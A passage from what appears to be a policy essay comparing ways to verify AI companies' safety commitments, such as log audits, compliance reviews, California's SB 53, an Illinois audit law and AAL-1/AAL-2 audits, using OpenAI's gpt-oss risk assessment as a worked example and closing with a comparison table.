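The auditor should ask for every log entry on the new model during the 14 days, rather than a random sample of all jobs. If staff ran 20,000 jobs a day, there would be 280,000 in that period. If ten of them broke the promise, a random sample of 60 would have about a 0.2% chance of including one. A search of the complete usage log for the model's name would find all ten, unless somebody had disguised or deleted the entries. Asking for one model's entries is also a smaller request than asking for access to all the company's logs. The main remaining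 gap at AAL-2 would be a hidden copy of the model, which an auditor could hope to find only at a higher level.

### What a checker could confirm about gpt-oss

OpenAI based its judgement of gpt-oss on the malicious fine-tuning tests that METR reviewed. An auditor can check whether staff carried out the training and tests as described, whether the published scores match the logs, and whether the company disclosed results that contradicted its judgement.

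The last of these checks requires a complete list of the tests. Suppose the researchers had trained 12 versions of the model on different data, two of them had beaten the expert baseline on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI had published only the average score. Someone reading the paper would see one reassuring number. An auditor with the list of training jobs could ask for all 12 scores, find the two high ones and report that OpenAI had left out contrary results.

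The auditor would still need expert judgement to interpret those two scores. A model that corrects mistakes in written laboratory instructions may or may not help a beginner do the work in a lab. Experts could also disagree about how much more capability a well-funded attacker could get out of the model, and about how much help to an attacker should count as High.

Outsiders have unusually good access to gpt-oss because they can download it. A university laboratory could repeat the published tests or try to train the model more effectively than OpenAI did. If its training worked better, the laboratory would have good evidence that OpenAI had underestimated the danger, but it would also have created a more dangerous model and would have to be careful about what it published. The discovery could come at any time after the release, and although it would damage OpenAI's reputation, people would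 still have the copies they had downloaded.

The laboratory also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had followed its own pre-registered thresholds, which the company withheld even from METR. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* makes a similar complaint about the Critical level in cybersecurity. It argues that OpenAI's process "can be followed perfectly, and we still learn nothing", because the company has not published the standard it applies. The post recommends that companies publish their criteria before making a judgement.

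A compliance reviewer with access to OpenAI's files could settle the point that METR had to leave open. The reviewer could check whether staff had written down the thresholds before the first test results arrived, compare the scores with those thresholds, and check whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen all the results. These findings would be useful even if nobody outside OpenAI ever saw the thresholds, but they would not show that OpenAI had set the thresholds at the right level.

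METR's review took place before the release, when OpenAI could still improve the tests. A finding that arrives after the release is much less useful if nobody can recall the model.

OpenAI released gpt-oss before SB 53 took effect. If it released a similar model now, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment. If its judgement turned out to be wrong, OpenAI would not necessarily have broken the law, because it might have made that judgement reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general would have a much stronger case if OpenAI had hidden the two high scores in the example. The unredacted documents the company must keep might not include the test logs, so the attorney general would probably have to get the logs through an investigation, months or years after the release.

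In Illinois, an auditor examining a similar model in 2028 would check whether the company had carried out the assessment its framework described and whether its statements about the results were misleading. The auditor could report the missing scores. If no scores were missing and the company had followed its procedure, the auditor would have no basis in the act for rejecting the company's conclusion, because the act doesn't define a dangerous level of capability. The report might also come a year after people had started downloading the model.

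An AAL-1 auditor's own tests could reveal a serious danger, but an audit at this level can easily miss capabilities that a skilled attacker could bring out with further training, and OpenAI's judgement depends on those capabilities. Finding no evidence of High capability in three weeks of testing would therefore only weakly support OpenAI's judgement.

At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of OpenAI's tests and could also try other methods of further training. If the results matched OpenAI's, readers would have good reason to trust the measurements and somewhat better reason to trust the judgement, though another expert could reach a different judgement from the same evidence. Neither level of audit carries its own penalty, but the company would suffer if a customer, insurer or regulator acted on the findings.

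Applying a numerical threshold would still require judgement. One test in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is whether progress is twice as fast as before. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. That is so close to double that the answer could depend on how the assessor measures progress and which earlier period they compare it with.

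### The arrangements side by side

Entries marked "inferred" follow from an arrangement's rules or from current practice, and no published case has tested them on these two commitments.

| | Who writes the criteria | Who checks | Access | What the public learns, and when | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public judgement | The company, though critics may apply their own standards | Journalists, researchers and watchdog groups | Published documents; for gpt-oss, also the model | Any criticism, as soon as someone publishes it; a broken wait probably only after a leak (inferred) | Bad publicity |
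| Compliance review | The company, in its own policy | A reviewer, usually one the company picks | Whatever the company grants; permissions, logs and test thresholds would be enough for most factual claims (inferred) | Whatever the company agrees to publish, possibly nothing | None by law, unless the findings reveal a breach of one (inferred) |
| SB 53 | The company, in its framework; the state bans misleading statements | No routine checker; the attorney general can bring a case | Published documents and private summaries; logs only through an investigation (inferred) | Frameworks and release reports; a breach might emerge only in a court case (inferred) | Up to $1 million per violation |
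| Illinois audit | Mostly the company, in its framework, under headings set by the state | An independent auditor the company chooses and pays | Materials "reasonably necessary", which should include logs (inferred); access to models is unclear | A summary and redacted report, within 30 days of the company receiving the audit | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
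| AAL-1 audit | The company's claims and policies, plus outside standards where they exist | An independent evaluator | The model, a few internal documents and written statements | A summary that the auditor confirms is fair, after weeks or months | None of its own; customers, insurers or regulators might act (inferred) |
| AAL-2 audit | The same sources as AAL-1 | One or more accredited evaluators | Deeper access to models, samples of logs, compute records, decision records and staff | A summary that the auditor confirms is fair, after several months at least | None of its own; customers, insurers or regulators might act (inferred) |
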